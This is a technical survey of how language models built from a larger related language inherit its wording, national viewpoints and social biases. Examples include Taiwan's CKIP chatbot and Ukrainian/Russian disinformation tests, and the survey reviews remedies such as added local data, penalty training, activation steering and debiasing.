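The team then tested whether these differences affect a practical task. They trained a model to predict people's jobs from short English biographies, with names and pronouns removed, and then trained it further on a small set of Spanish ones. They balanced the training biographies by gender. The gap in the next table is the difference in accuracy between women's and men's biographies, averaged over all jobs. "Debiased English" means English embeddings after a procedure that removes much of their gender bias.

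| Reference language | Accuracy in Spanish (%) | Gap between women and men (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39.2 | 7.97 |
| Debiased English | 37.4 | 5.93 |
| French | 37.6 | 4.87 |
| Spanish | 35.7 | 4.53 |
| German | 34.1 | 4.07 |

Both remedies reduced the gap, and changing the reference language worked better than debiasing English. But accuracy also fell, and the least accurate model had the smallest gap. Low accuracy for everyone leaves less room for a difference between men and women. In the other direction, from Spanish to English, the gap was between 8.5 and 9.5 points whichever reference the team used.

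The gap with English as the reference nearly tripled, from 2.83 points, after the team balanced the biographies. This is hard to explain, because balancing should have removed one source of bias. The remedies may work, but this test is too unstable to measure how well.

Developers now rarely align separate sets of embeddings. The closest step today is setting starting values for a new tokeniser. Zhao and colleagues also tried multilingual BERT, which needs no alignment. When it learned from English biographies first, the gap was 5.5 points in Spanish, 7.5 in German and 9.0 in French. When it learned only from biographies in the target language, the gaps were 4.2, 4.9 and 8.8. Transfer from English looks worse in all three languages, though the two tests did not cover exactly the same jobs.

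### No direct test for a sister language

Later work mostly compares how biased one model is in different languages. *SESGO* (2025) gave six models matching prompts in English and Spanish that didn't contain enough information for a definite answer. Three of the models were more biased in Spanish, and those based on Llama 3.1 were about 1.5 times as biased. With prompts written for Spanish-speaking cultures instead of matched to English ones, five of the six were more biased than in English. In another comparison, all the models were more biased in English. Such results show that a test in one language can't replace a test in another, but they don't show where a bias came from.

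No published experiment appears to have used a control model to test whether Catalan or Galician models inherit prejudices from Spanish, or Nepali models from Hindi. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on social bias in a Nepali context, so the target-language part of such a test exists for Nepali.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) looked for prejudices common in India, such as those about caste and the Muslim minority, in embeddings for several Indian languages. These biases were strong in Hindi but mostly not statistically significant in Marathi, Punjabi, Urdu, Bengali or Telugu. A Marathi model built from Hindi could therefore pick up associations that are weaker in Marathi text. Real biases are harder to detect in smaller collections of text, however, so the difference between the languages may be smaller than it looks.

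Catalan has the best tools for a direct test. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) presents matching sets of 27,320 questions in Spanish and Catalan. Each question follows a short scene with two people from different groups, such as a man and a woman, and might ask which of them is bad at maths. In one version, the scene doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. In the other version, the scene gives the answer, which tests whether the model sticks to the stereotype even when the evidence contradicts it.

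Researchers adapted an American test and asked people in Spain which stereotypes they had encountered. Of the 25 American templates about age, 23 applied in Spain unchanged, but only 6 of the 25 about nationality did. A developer who translates a test from a larger country without adapting it could miss the prejudices that matter locally.

The Spanish and Catalan sets also have a category for the regions of Spain. This category would be the most interesting part of a sister-language test, because Spanish text contains stereotypes about Catalans, for example that they are stingy. A Catalan model built from Spanish might repeat these stereotypes to Catalans.

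### The Taiwanese chatbot that celebrated on 1 October

The best-known case of a model inheriting a national viewpoint comes from Taiwan. Taiwan writes Mandarin in traditional characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, and the two standards also differ in vocabulary. Far more text comes from the mainland, which makes it a tempting source of training data.

In October 2023 the CKIP Lab, a language-processing group at Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a trial chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b. The lab announced it on 6 October, according to a news item reposted by NKUST, a Taiwanese university. Users soon published some of the chatbot's answers, and Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) collected them.

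| Question | The chatbot's answer | Correct answer for Taiwan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| When is National Day? | 1 October | 10 October |
| Who is the national leader? | Xi Jinping | Tsai Ing-wen |
| What is the national anthem? | *March of the Volunteers* | *Three Principles of the People* |
| Who created you? | Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | The CKIP Lab |

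The academy removed the chatbot on 9 October, the day before Taiwan's National Day.

Mainland text could have entered the model at several points. The model was partly based on Llama 2, whose training data included some Chinese web pages. Radio Free Asia reports that it was also based on Atom-7B. According to Llama Chinese Community and AtomEcho's *Atom-7B* model card, Atom-7B is Llama 2 trained further on a large amount of Chinese text, including web pages, news, books and encyclopedias.

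The CKIP researcher then added more data. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) lists Wikipedia in traditional characters, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG), a mainland collection of instructions with answers. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) also lists dolly-15K. It describes both instruction sets as mainland Chinese, although the original dolly-15K comes from Databricks, an American company. The researcher converted the simplified characters in both sets to traditional ones.

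Academia Sinica said the chatbot was the unofficial work of individual researchers and not a rival to ChatGPT. It was meant to process traditional Chinese, for example to analyse people and events of the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge told reporters that questions about the anthem and National Day were outside the intended use, and that such programs tend to "hallucinate". The academy's president, James Liao, said the researcher had put an untested program online so that the public could help test it, and had only converted the data from one script to the other. According to a Taipei Times (2023) editorial, the academy admitted that the Chinese datasets had caused the answers and promised a task force to prevent a repeat.

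Hallucination alone is a poor explanation, because random errors would not all point to Beijing. It is less clear which data was responsible. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the academy, told the Taipei Times that the problem was Chinese web content inherited through Llama 2, which suggests the source was pre-training. Liao's account suggests it was the converted instructions. The chatbot's claim to come from Fudan and Shanghai supports Liao's account, since chatbots often introduce themselves in training conversations but rarely on web pages. Training the same model without the converted data and asking it the same questions would help check this, but nobody has published the results of such a test.

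### Why a new script kept the old viewpoint

Suppose the data contained the sentence 我国的国庆节是10月1日, "Our country's National Day is 1 October". Conversion to traditional characters turns it into 我國的國慶節是10月1日, with the date unchanged. The original is true for a reader in Beijing, but the converted sentence is false for a reader in Taipei, because "our country" now refers to a different country. The software can't detect this error because every character is correct.

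The same thing happens with vocabulary. The mainland word for "software" is 软件. Converting it character by character gives 軟件, but people in Taiwan say 軟體. Users complained about the chatbot's word choice as well as its politics.

Converting simplified characters to traditional ones may have made the problem worse. A model that trains on both scripts can learn that simplified characters tend to go with mainland facts and traditional ones with Taiwanese facts. Converting the data removes that clue and teaches the model to give mainland answers in Taiwan's script. Even so, a month after the incident, the chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association told the Taipei Times that researchers convert characters to keep out Chinese influence.

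### Which side models take on Taiwan

*Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models* (Lin and Fan, 2024) provides some evidence that models treat the script as a clue. Lin and Fan asked eight models whether they agreed with 20 statements about China and its relations with Taiwan, in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. The table gives the share of answers that matched the Chinese government's position, leaving out neutral answers and refusals.

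| Model | Developed in | Simplified (%) | Traditional (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | China | 75 | 55 | 45 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | China | 73 | 40 | 75 |
| GLM-4-9B | China | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | China | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| TAIDE-LX-7B | Taiwan | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-8B | Taiwan | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Breeze-7B | Taiwan | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | United States | 15 | 15 | 10 |

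Qwen2 and GLM-4 each gave four more pro-Beijing answers in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Each model answered the same questions in both scripts, so the difference must come from the form of the prompt. Four answers out of 20 is a small difference, but GLM-4 gave 12 pro-Beijing answers in simplified Chinese and 3 in English, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Lin and Fan conclude that most models reflect the prevailing view of the country that developed them. The table only partly supports this. Yi is a Chinese model, but its answers mostly disagreed with Beijing's view. InternLM's 75% in English represents three of its four non-neutral answers, and its other 16 answers were neutral.

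TAIDE's result is the most surprising because its developers added only data from Taiwanese sources, such as government documents and newspapers, yet it agreed with Beijing far more often than the American Llama 3.1 did. TAIDE may not have been following a consistent position. A model that answers at random would score 50% on average, and with 20 statements the standard error is about 11 points, so all three of TAIDE's scores are compatible with guessing. Asking each question again in reverse ("Taiwan is..." and "Taiwan is not...") would show whether its answers are consistent.

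The study doesn't test inheritance from mainland models. MediaTek Research's *Breeze-7B Technical Report* (2024) states that Breeze was built on Mistral-7B, a French model. The other two Taiwanese models come from Meta's Llama family. The three Taiwanese models' mostly low scores therefore can't show that a Taiwanese developer could safely start from Qwen.

### Ukrainian and Russian

Ukrainian and Russian are also closely related, and texts in the two languages often express opposing views. Smirnov (2026) used the pair in *The Language You Ask In* to study the effect of prompt language alone. ChatGPT 5.2 analysed the same English document twice, once in a conversation in Russian and once in Ukrainian. The document was a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups warned the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, not to cross certain "red lines".

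Both analyses got the basic facts right, including the date, the kinds of groups that had signed and Zelensky's 73% of the vote, but their judgements were very different. In Russian, the signatories were a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" of an elected leader. In Ukrainian, they were a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and "watchdogs". Smirnov points out that the Russian wording resembles Russian state criticism of Ukrainian activists, and the Ukrainian wording resembles Western political science.

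The most likely reason is that Russian and Ukrainian writers describe these groups differently, and the model learned both descriptions. But the comparison used only one document and one conversation per language, and a second conversation in Russian might have been milder. ChatGPT had also translated the document in each conversation before analysing it, so a loaded word in the translation could have affected the rest of the conversation.

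Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, ran a larger test that included versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B adapted to Ukrainian (Lapa and MamayLM) and Russian (Saiga). They chose ten disputes, such as whether Ukraine is a distinct nation and whether Russian forces committed atrocities at Bucha. For each dispute, they asked the models to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian disinformation.

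They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two styles. The analytical prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments and then give its percentages. The conversational one asked for a short summary of each position first. These are the averages for analytical prompts in Russian:

| Model | Adapted for | Support for the factual position (%) | Difference from Gemma (points) |
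|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | No particular country | 70.0 | – |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5 | −19.5 |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5 | +7.5 |
| Saiga | Russian | 78.0 | +8.0 |

Lapa gave more weight to the Russian position on six of the ten disputes. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the factual side 30%, compared with 95% from Saiga. Both models listed similar facts, such as the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. Saiga's answer labelled the Russian claims propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as one side of a scholarly debate.

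Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian-oriented model resists Russian disinformation least. This is true of Lapa but not MamayLM, which was also made for Ukrainian and did almost as well as Saiga. The finding is better read as a warning that a model's intended audience doesn't predict its political bias.

Lapa also scored below Saiga on prompts that weren't in Russian, by 15 points in English and 19 in Ukrainian, though the gap was largest in Russian, at 27.5 points. Something in Lapa's further training must have lowered its Russian score, because Gemma averaged 70% on the same prompts and Lapa scored only 50.5%. The researchers suggest that Lapa may fall back on what Gemma learned from Russian text when answering in Russian, but that can't explain a score so far below Gemma's. They also suggest that Lapa's training data was mainly literary and everyday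 Ukrainian, with little political argument, but they did not inspect the data.

The percentages are unreliable. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was much stronger but gave it 35%. With the conversational prompt, it gave 75%. In Russian, MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average with analytical prompts, but this lead disappeared with conversational ones. The researchers got identical percentages from each model when they repeated a question five times, but only because they had turned off random sampling. Rewording the questions would have been a better check.

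Answers were more stable on some topics. On the annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the factual position 75% in Russian, and even Lapa never went below 60% on atrocities. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large amount of legal and forensic documentation on both subjects. If they are right, inherited viewpoints will be most troublesome on questions of identity and legitimacy, where there is less such documentation.

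### Separating the source, the new data and the prompt

A biased answer can come from the source model, the data the developer added, or the language of the question, so testing for each cause requires a separate comparison.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | The source language, using a control model | Added data and questions |
| Added data | The stage of training, before and after adding it | Source model and questions |
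| Prompt language | The language of the questions | Finished model |

The comparison of Gemma with its three descendants is an example of the test in the second row, and the ChatGPT experiment is an example of the third. No study has run the test in the first row for a sister language. In the CKIP case, the source models, the added data and the script all differed from what a Taiwanese developer would have wanted, and there was no comparison model.

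An invented test for Catalan shows how the comparisons fit together. A team builds one model from Spanish and a control from extra English, then trains both on the same Catalan text. It asks questions of the *CaBBQ* type for which the right answer is "unknown", and scores each model as

(stereotyped answers − answers that reverse the stereotype) ÷ all questions.

| Model | Asked in Catalan | Asked in Spanish |
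|---|---|---|
| Built from Spanish, before Catalan training | 13% | 16% |
| Built from Spanish, after Catalan training | 12% | 15% |
| English control, before Catalan training | 5% | 7% |
| English control, after Catalan training | 8% | 8% |

The finished Spanish-built model has a bias of 12% when tested in Catalan. The control, which lacks the extra Spanish, has a bias of 8%, so Spanish accounts for about 4 points. Without the control, a team might blame Spanish for all 12%. Catalan training raised the control's bias from 5% to 8%, which suggests that the Catalan text also contains stereotypes. The Spanish-built model's bias is 3 points higher when it is asked in Spanish, which matters in Catalonia because most users speak both languages.

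Part of that 4-point difference could still come from a difference in ability. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues found that more accurate models often relied more on stereotypes. A model built from Spanish will probably understand Catalan better than the control does, so it may recognise more of the stereotypes in the questions. The team should also compare versions of the two models that are equally accurate on questions where the scene gives the answer. If the difference in bias remains, Spanish is a much more convincing explanation.

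Testing for national viewpoint requires a different set of questions, whose correct answers depend on the country, such as the date of the national holiday, the emergency number or the name of the parliament. The developer counts how often the model gives the source country's answer, first with no location and then after the user has mentioned where they live. If a European Portuguese model gives Brazilian answers only when no location is mentioned, its default is wrong, and a standing instruction could correct it. If it still gives them after the user mentions living in Porto, it may not have learned the Portuguese answers, in which case the developer will have to add them to the training data.

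## Reducing inherited errors and bias

A developer who finds Brazilian wording in a European Portuguese model can train it on better text, change which outputs the training rewards, or correct the model as it generates text. Corrections during generation take the fewest resources, but they can only bring out what the model has already learned. Researchers have tested most of these remedies against English or French influence, and only a few against influence from closely related languages.

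### More text in the right variety

AMALIA, the model that kept most reliably to European Portuguese in P3B3, is the fullest example of using training data to reduce inherited errors. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) started from EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, and changed the last phase of its pre-training. They then fine-tuned it on instructions and finally used preference training, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request so that it favours the one marked as better.

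| Stage | European Portuguese added | Share of the stage's data | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of pre-training | 5.8 billion tokens of web text | About 5% | 20,480 |
| Fine-tuning | About 565 million tokens | About 17% | 4,864 |
| Preference training | At least 180,000 pairs of answers | About 38% | 768 |

The web text came from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive, which supplied 195 terabytes of raw files. The team dropped every site with a Brazilian *.br* address, removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and kept the text that a quality classifier rated medium or high. Removing *.br* sites is an easy way to cut Brazilian text, but it misses what Brazilians write on *.com* sites. The report describes no further check for Brazilian Portuguese.

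Most of AMALIA's fine-tuning text was synthetic. The team machine-translated existing examples or had Google's Gemma 3 27B write new ones, while a linguist compiled only 200 examples on points such as spelling and idioms. AMALIA could therefore have picked up some of Gemma's tendencies while learning Portuguese from this text.

The next table has two measures. The variety score rates, from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European), conversations that asked for European Portuguese. An older judge gave these scores, so they aren't comparable with the P3B3 scores in the earlier section. The second measure is a set of 70 sentences with a gap. In one about buying a ticket at the train station, for example, the model chooses between European *comboios* and Brazilian *trem*.

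| Model | Variety score | European word chosen (out of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 70.5 | 41 |
| AMALIA after fine-tuning | 91.3 | 50 |
| AMALIA after preference training | 95.9 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 27.8 | 27 |
| Gervásio-8B | 24.7 | 21 |

AMALIA's variety score is far above EuroLLM's, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which change was responsible. AMALIA was also trained on about 60 billion extra tokens, with more computer code and some very long documents, and its fine-tuning was entirely different. Nobody trained a version without the Arquivo.pt text, or with Brazilian text in its place. The comparison before and after preference training is cleaner because it involves only one model. That stage added 4.6 points to the variety score. The second measure moved by three sentences in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

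P3B3 left open whether the last two rows show the effect of fine-tuning for European Portuguese. They do, because Simplício and colleagues identify Gervásio-8B as Llama 3.1-8B fine-tuned for that variety. The fine-tuning didn't raise either score. Fine-tuning with different examples might have worked, but this result is a reason not to rely on fine-tuning alone.

The method has drawbacks besides computing time. The first attempt at preference training weakened some of the model's Portuguese, which is why the team added the 180,000 pairs. Even in the final version, the school mathematics score fell from 58.8% to 52.4%. Few small languages have enough text to repeat the first stage.

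### Adding constructions that the larger language lacks

A team with little text can change what that text contains. Lin, Thaler and colleagues (2025), in *Construction-Based Reduction of Translationese for Low-Resource Languages*, tried this for Bavarian, whose closest large relative is Standard German. A model that translates German word for word can produce acceptable Bavarian that still sounds like German. The team therefore chose a construction that German doesn't have, in which Bavarian can repeat the article around an intensifier, so that "a very jolly boy" is literally "a right a jolly boy".

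They started with Bavarian Wikipedia, which GPT-4 translated into German. A program then looked for an article, an adjective and a noun in a row, and edited both sides of the pair:

| | German | Bavarian |
|---|---|---|
| Before | *Ein heiliger Lebensbaum* ("a sacred tree of life") | *A heiliga Lebnsbaam* |
| After | *Ein **sehr** heiliger Lebensbaum* ("a very sacred tree of life") | *A **recht a** heiliga Lebnsbaam* |

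The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to translate German into Bavarian twice, once on the original pairs and once on the edited ones. Two native speakers compared the translations of 141 sentences. They judged the second model's version more idiomatic and correct in 103 cases, worse in 19 and equal in 19. The construction was possible in 82 sentences, and the model used it in 70.

The two models differed only in the edited data, so the edits must have caused the improvement. However, the researchers had edited the test sentences in the same way as the training text, so the German usually contained the cue *sehr* ("very"). The result shows that the model learned one construction and when to use it, but not that ordinary Bavarian translations got better. Both judges also co-authored the study.

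The model also used the construction where speakers wouldn't, and the judges found 28 of the 70 uses questionable. One was in a computing article, which described the # symbol as "a very final hash sign". The program had inserted the construction into encyclopedia text whether or not it suited the sentence, and the model learned to do the same. The model rarely used the construction where the grammar didn't allow it, adding the second article only 4 times in 200 phrases with no intensifier.

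This pilot is one of the few tests on a closely related language, and it needed no extra Bavarian text. For another language, speakers would need to choose a common construction that the related language lacks and approve the kinds of sentences in which it should be used.

### Penalising the larger language's patterns

Ordinary training shows a model correct sentences but no examples of errors to avoid. *NSL-MT* (Keita, Homan and Le, 2025), a method for machine translation, adds incorrect sentences and penalizes the model for assigning them high probability. These sentences come from rules that put French patterns into Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, three West African languages. One rule moves the adjective before the noun, as French does with *grand*, so Zarma *boro beeri* ("big person") becomes *beeri boro*.

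Each correct translation gets three to five wrong versions. The training procedure then tries to make this total as low as possible:

loss = −log P(y | x) + α × Σ s(v) × log P(v | x)

Here x is the sentence to translate, y is the correct translation and v is a wrong version. The weight s(v) is higher for more serious errors. For example, it is 1.0 for an agreement error and 0.7 for an inserted article. The team set α, the overall strength of the penalty, to 0.7.

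The same method could target Danish grammar in a Faroese model. Suppose the correct translation is *vit eru her* ("we are here"), and the rule replaces *eru* with *er* to give the Danish-style *vit er her*. If the model gives the correct sentence a log probability of −2 and the wrong one −3, the loss is 2 + 0.7 × 1.0 × (−3) = −0.1. If training lowers the wrong sentence's log probability to −6, the loss falls to −2.2. The rule has to check the subject first, because *hann er her* ("he is here") is correct Faroese and the model shouldn't learn to avoid it.

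The table gives BLEU scores for translation from French, first without the method and then with it. Before the experiment, AfriMT5 had been trained on 17 African languages and NLLB-200 on 200 languages.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Zarma | Bambara | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMT5 | 100 | 0.02 → 3.38 | 0.01 → 0.58 | 0.04 → 0.55 |
| AfriMT5 | 5,000 | 14.24 → 32.07 | 16.33 → 37.69 | 15.00 → 36.53 |
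| AfriMT5 | 15,000 | 19.36 → 36.62 | 28.44 → 44.51 | 24.58 → 43.33 |
| NLLB-200 | 15,000 | 38.33 → 42.82 | 53.27 → 55.11 | 47.61 → 49.31 |

With 100 pairs, the translations were useless either way. The gains were largest for AfriMT5 with thousands of pairs, and much smaller for NLLB-200, which was already good. The most useful rules were about word forms for Fulfulde and word order for Bambara.

However, a footnote casts doubt on this explanation. Keita and colleagues write there that their code replaces the penalty with (1 + α × s(v)) × CE(v) to keep the total positive, where CE(v) is the cross-entropy, −log P(v | x). If the code minimises this expression as written, it makes the wrong sentences more likely, and any gain would have to come from extra training on sentences that are mostly correct Zarma or Bambara.

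Some of the results fit that explanation. Changing the strength of the penalty between 0.3 and 0.9 made almost no difference, while raising the number of wrong versions per correct sentence from about two to six lifted the Zarma score from 19.4 to 30.7. The method also takes about four times as long to train, and the team doesn't report results for an ordinary model trained for that long. However, in a manual check of AfriMT5's translations, errors of grammar and word choice fell by 61% to 73% while errors of meaning fell by only 3%, which is the pattern a penalty on form should produce. Developers who try the method should check the sign of the penalty and train a comparison model without it for the same length of time.

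Writing the rules for all three languages took only about 15 hours with linguists and 10 hours of programming. But the experiments don't show how well the method works between related languages, because French is unrelated to these three and a second experiment used English with Igbo, Luganda and Swahili. The team also tested the method only on translation.

### Asking for the variety, and steering towards it

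The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "answer in European Portuguese". In the Portuguese tests by Ferreira and colleagues, this was enough for some models but not others. Repeating the instruction in every message may help with models that later revert.

When an instruction isn't enough, a developer can use *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activity as it generates text but leaves its weights the same. The developer runs matching sentences in two language varieties through the model and averages the differences between its internal states. This average is a direction from one variety to the other, and the developer adds a little of it to the model's internal state at each step of generation.

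*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies this to two varieties of English. The study covers six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and takes the steering direction from 7,000 tweets in African American English, each paired with a machine translation into standard English. The models then chose between a standard and an African American English continuation of a tweet in African American English. Before steering, they chose the African American English continuation 30% to 44% of the time. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised this rate by 6 to 12 percentage points, and steering by 18 to 24.

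Three native speakers on the research team also compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which model had been steered. They judged the steered text a better match for the variety in 73% of cases, and the ordinary text in 10%. They rarely found the steered text exaggerated. Steering had mostly small side effects. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics moved by at most 2.5 points, and five of the six models predicted standard English almost as well as before, while the perplexity of the sixth, Phi-3, rose by about 19%. Even with steering, the models chose the standard continuation for a third to a half of the tweets.

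Results for Arabic are less encouraging. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) compares steering with edits to individual neurons, the small units inside a model, for four dialects that compete with Modern Standard Arabic. In ALLaM-7B, steering raised average human ratings for all four dialects, for example from 3.70 to 4.23 for Egyptian. In Fanar-1-9B, ratings rose for two dialects and fell for the other two. Fanar's Moroccan became much less like Modern Standard Arabic, but its rating fell from 3.01 to 2.66, so moving away from the larger variety doesn't always produce good text in the smaller one.

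Neuron edits did worse than steering. They lowered Fanar's ratings for all four dialects but improved three of the four in ALLaM, mostly by less than steering did.

### Switching off neurons that trigger a change of language

Neuron edits have worked better when the unwanted language was English. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 8B, which often answered in English when users wrote in other languages. When an answer changed language, they replaced the token at that point with one from a multilingual version of the same model. This raised the share of answers entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%, which suggests that much of the problem came from a single wrong token that the rest of the answer followed.

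The team then looked for the neurons responsible for that choice. They scored each one by how much it raised the probability of the wrong token, and did the same in the multilingual version. They chose to switch off the 100 neurons whose scores differed most between the two versions. Most of the important neurons were in the last layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language.

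| Language of the prompt | Lines in the right language, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 23.0 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 89.4 |
| Indonesian | 27.3 | 78.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 50.0 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 40.3 |
| Average of 14 languages | 35.7 | 77.8 |

The model lost little ability, with accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another falling from 46.4% to 44.9%. Nie and colleagues consider the edit as good as multilingual training for most languages, but the multilingual version got about 98% of lines right. Their best method for finding the neurons also needs that version, and a developer who already has it could use it instead of editing the other model.

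Switching off one language's neurons to reduce its influence on another may not work when the two are related, because the method depends on them using different neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found a strong overlap between the neurons for Indonesian and Malay. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between related languages than between unrelated ones. Switching off the Danish neurons in a Faroese model could therefore damage its Faroese. Shared neurons might also be why neuron edits did poorly on Arabic dialects.

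Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches to make Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default, again moving the model away from English. They steered only a small set of internal features linked to the chosen language. Their score for how firmly Hindi was the default rose from 0.10 to 0.38 with an instruction and to 0.78 with steering. They present this as an improvement in translation, question answering and other tasks, but their results show a task score 0.01 lower than before. They also warn that steering can't give a model an ability it never had, and that languages with very little data still need more text and training.

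### Carrying debiasing over from English

Methods for reducing social prejudice exist mostly for English, which raises the question of whether they also work for small languages. In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) applied three of these methods to XLM-R, a multilingual BERT-type model, using English Wikipedia text, and then measured bias in English, Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian.

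- *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds copies of sentences with the group changed, such as *businesswoman* for *businessman*, and trains the model further on both.
- *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during further training, so that the model relies less on any one association.
- *SentenceDebias* compares the model's internal states for such pairs, finds the main direction in which they differ, and removes it. If h is the internal state and v is that direction, with length 1, the new state is h − (h · v)v.

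To measure bias, they took pairs of sentences that differed in the group mentioned and compared the probabilities the model gave them. A larger gap means a higher bias score. The effect of each method is

reduction = (score before − score after) ÷ score before × 100%.

A fall from 50 to 40, for example, is a reduction of 20%.

| Language | Counterfactual data (%) | Dropout (%) | SentenceDebias (%) |
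|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 9.6 | 22.4 |
| Chinese | 5.3 | 2.7 | 38.0 |
| Russian | 6.3 | 5.0 | 23.9 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 4.6 | 34.3 |
| Indonesian | 5.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |

All three methods carried over to the other languages to some extent. The two that retrain the model on English lost about half or more of their effect in most cases, whereas SentenceDebias worked at least as well as in English. Zhou and Lu suggest that the model stores some prejudices in much the same direction whatever the language. A large percentage reduction can still leave a lot of bias. Thai started at 63.4, so a 34.3% reduction leaves it at about 41.6, higher than English before any treatment.

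The study reports no test of whether the treated model lost ability, which weakens the result. A model that understands less can also get a low bias score. Qwen 2.5, which doesn't officially support Thai, scored 13.0 in Thai and 26.4 in Chinese, and Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension. SentenceDebias could have lowered scores partly by removing information that the model needs. A developer should compare accuracy on an ordinary task before and after treatment.

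The bias test was also American, translated with Google Translate. It can't show whether the methods reduce prejudices that matter in Thailand, or stereotypes about Catalans in a Catalan model built from Spanish. The developer would have to write local word pairs for those. No two of the five languages are closely related, and the researchers didn't try the debiasing methods on a model that generates text.

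### Why better grammar can leave prejudice in place

In Galician, "the nurse is tall" is *a enfermeira é alta* for a woman and *o enfermeiro é alto* for a man. Because both sentences are correct, penalizing Spanish grammar or borrowing constructions from good Galician prose does not push the model toward using the masculine form more often. If most nurses in the Galician text are women, more Galician training could even strengthen the bias toward the feminine form.

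Debiasing can in turn harm grammar. In Galician, the choice of *alta* over *alto* depends on the gender of *enfermeira*. If SentenceDebias removes the direction that separates women from men, it may remove some of the information the model uses for agreement. Swapping words in the training text has a similar risk, since changing *enfermeira* to *enfermeiro* without changing the article and adjective creates an ungrammatical sentence. Russian also marks gender, but Zhou and Lu didn't test the model's Russian grammar after debiasing. Developers should therefore rerun the grammar tests after any debiasing and the bias tests after any work on grammar.

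### A plan for 40 hours of speakers' time

Suppose a small team has built a Galician model from Spanish, and two native speakers can spend 40 hours in total working on it. All the results below are invented.

The speakers spend 6 hours reading 300 random sentences from the Galician training text. If a noticeable share is Spanish, the team should filter the text and retrain before doing anything else, because the Spanish text would counteract every later remedy. Here the speakers find only two Spanish sentences, so the team moves on.

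Testing the model's replies takes 10 hours. The model answers 50 prompts twice, with and without a request for standard Galician. Galician speakers then mark every Spanish word or construction without knowing which replies had the request. They find 240 errors without it and 180 with it. The request removes only a quarter of the errors, but it is worth keeping because it adds no work.

Choosing the remedy takes 5 hours. The speakers sort the remaining 180 errors, and the three constructions from the Galician sentence-pair test, such as *vou a comer* for *vou comer*, account for 120 of them. Because so few patterns cause most of the errors, the best use of the remaining time is to write rules that generate wrong sentences. The speakers help write the rules and check 100 of the generated sentences to make sure that none is acceptable Galician.

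The team can use these sentences with the NSL-MT penalty or as the rejected answers in preference training. No published study has tested either method on Galician and Spanish, so for comparison the team trains a second copy of the model for the same length of time on the correct sentences alone.

In the retest, which takes 8 hours, both copies answer 50 new prompts. If the speakers find 70 Spanish forms in the first copy's answers and 165 in the second's, the wrong sentences helped. If both fall to about 70, the extra training was enough and the rules were unnecessary. The speakers also note whether the first copy avoids any correct wording that resembles Spanish.

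The bias test takes 8 hours. The speakers write roughly 60 short questions on local stereotypes and on facts that differ between Galicia and the rest of Spain. The team uses them to test the versions of the model from before and after the grammar work.

That leaves three hours for disagreements between the speakers. Different findings would have called for different remedies:

| What the speakers find | What to try first |
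|---|---|
| A request for Galician removes most errors | Make it a standing instruction and repeat it in every turn |
| Few errors, but hardly any constructions that Spanish lacks, such as *é hora de irmos* ("it's time for us to go") | Add examples of them, in contexts that the speakers approve |
| Whole replies in Spanish | Fine-tune on more varied Galician instructions, or try steering if retraining is too expensive |
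| Errors spread across vocabulary and grammar | Get more Galician text, or go back and try another source or a merge |
| Good Galician with stereotyped answers | Add local examples with the groups swapped, then check accuracy and grammar again |
| Facts about Madrid where the user needs facts about Galicia | State the location in the standing instruction, and add Galician text with the right answers if that fails |
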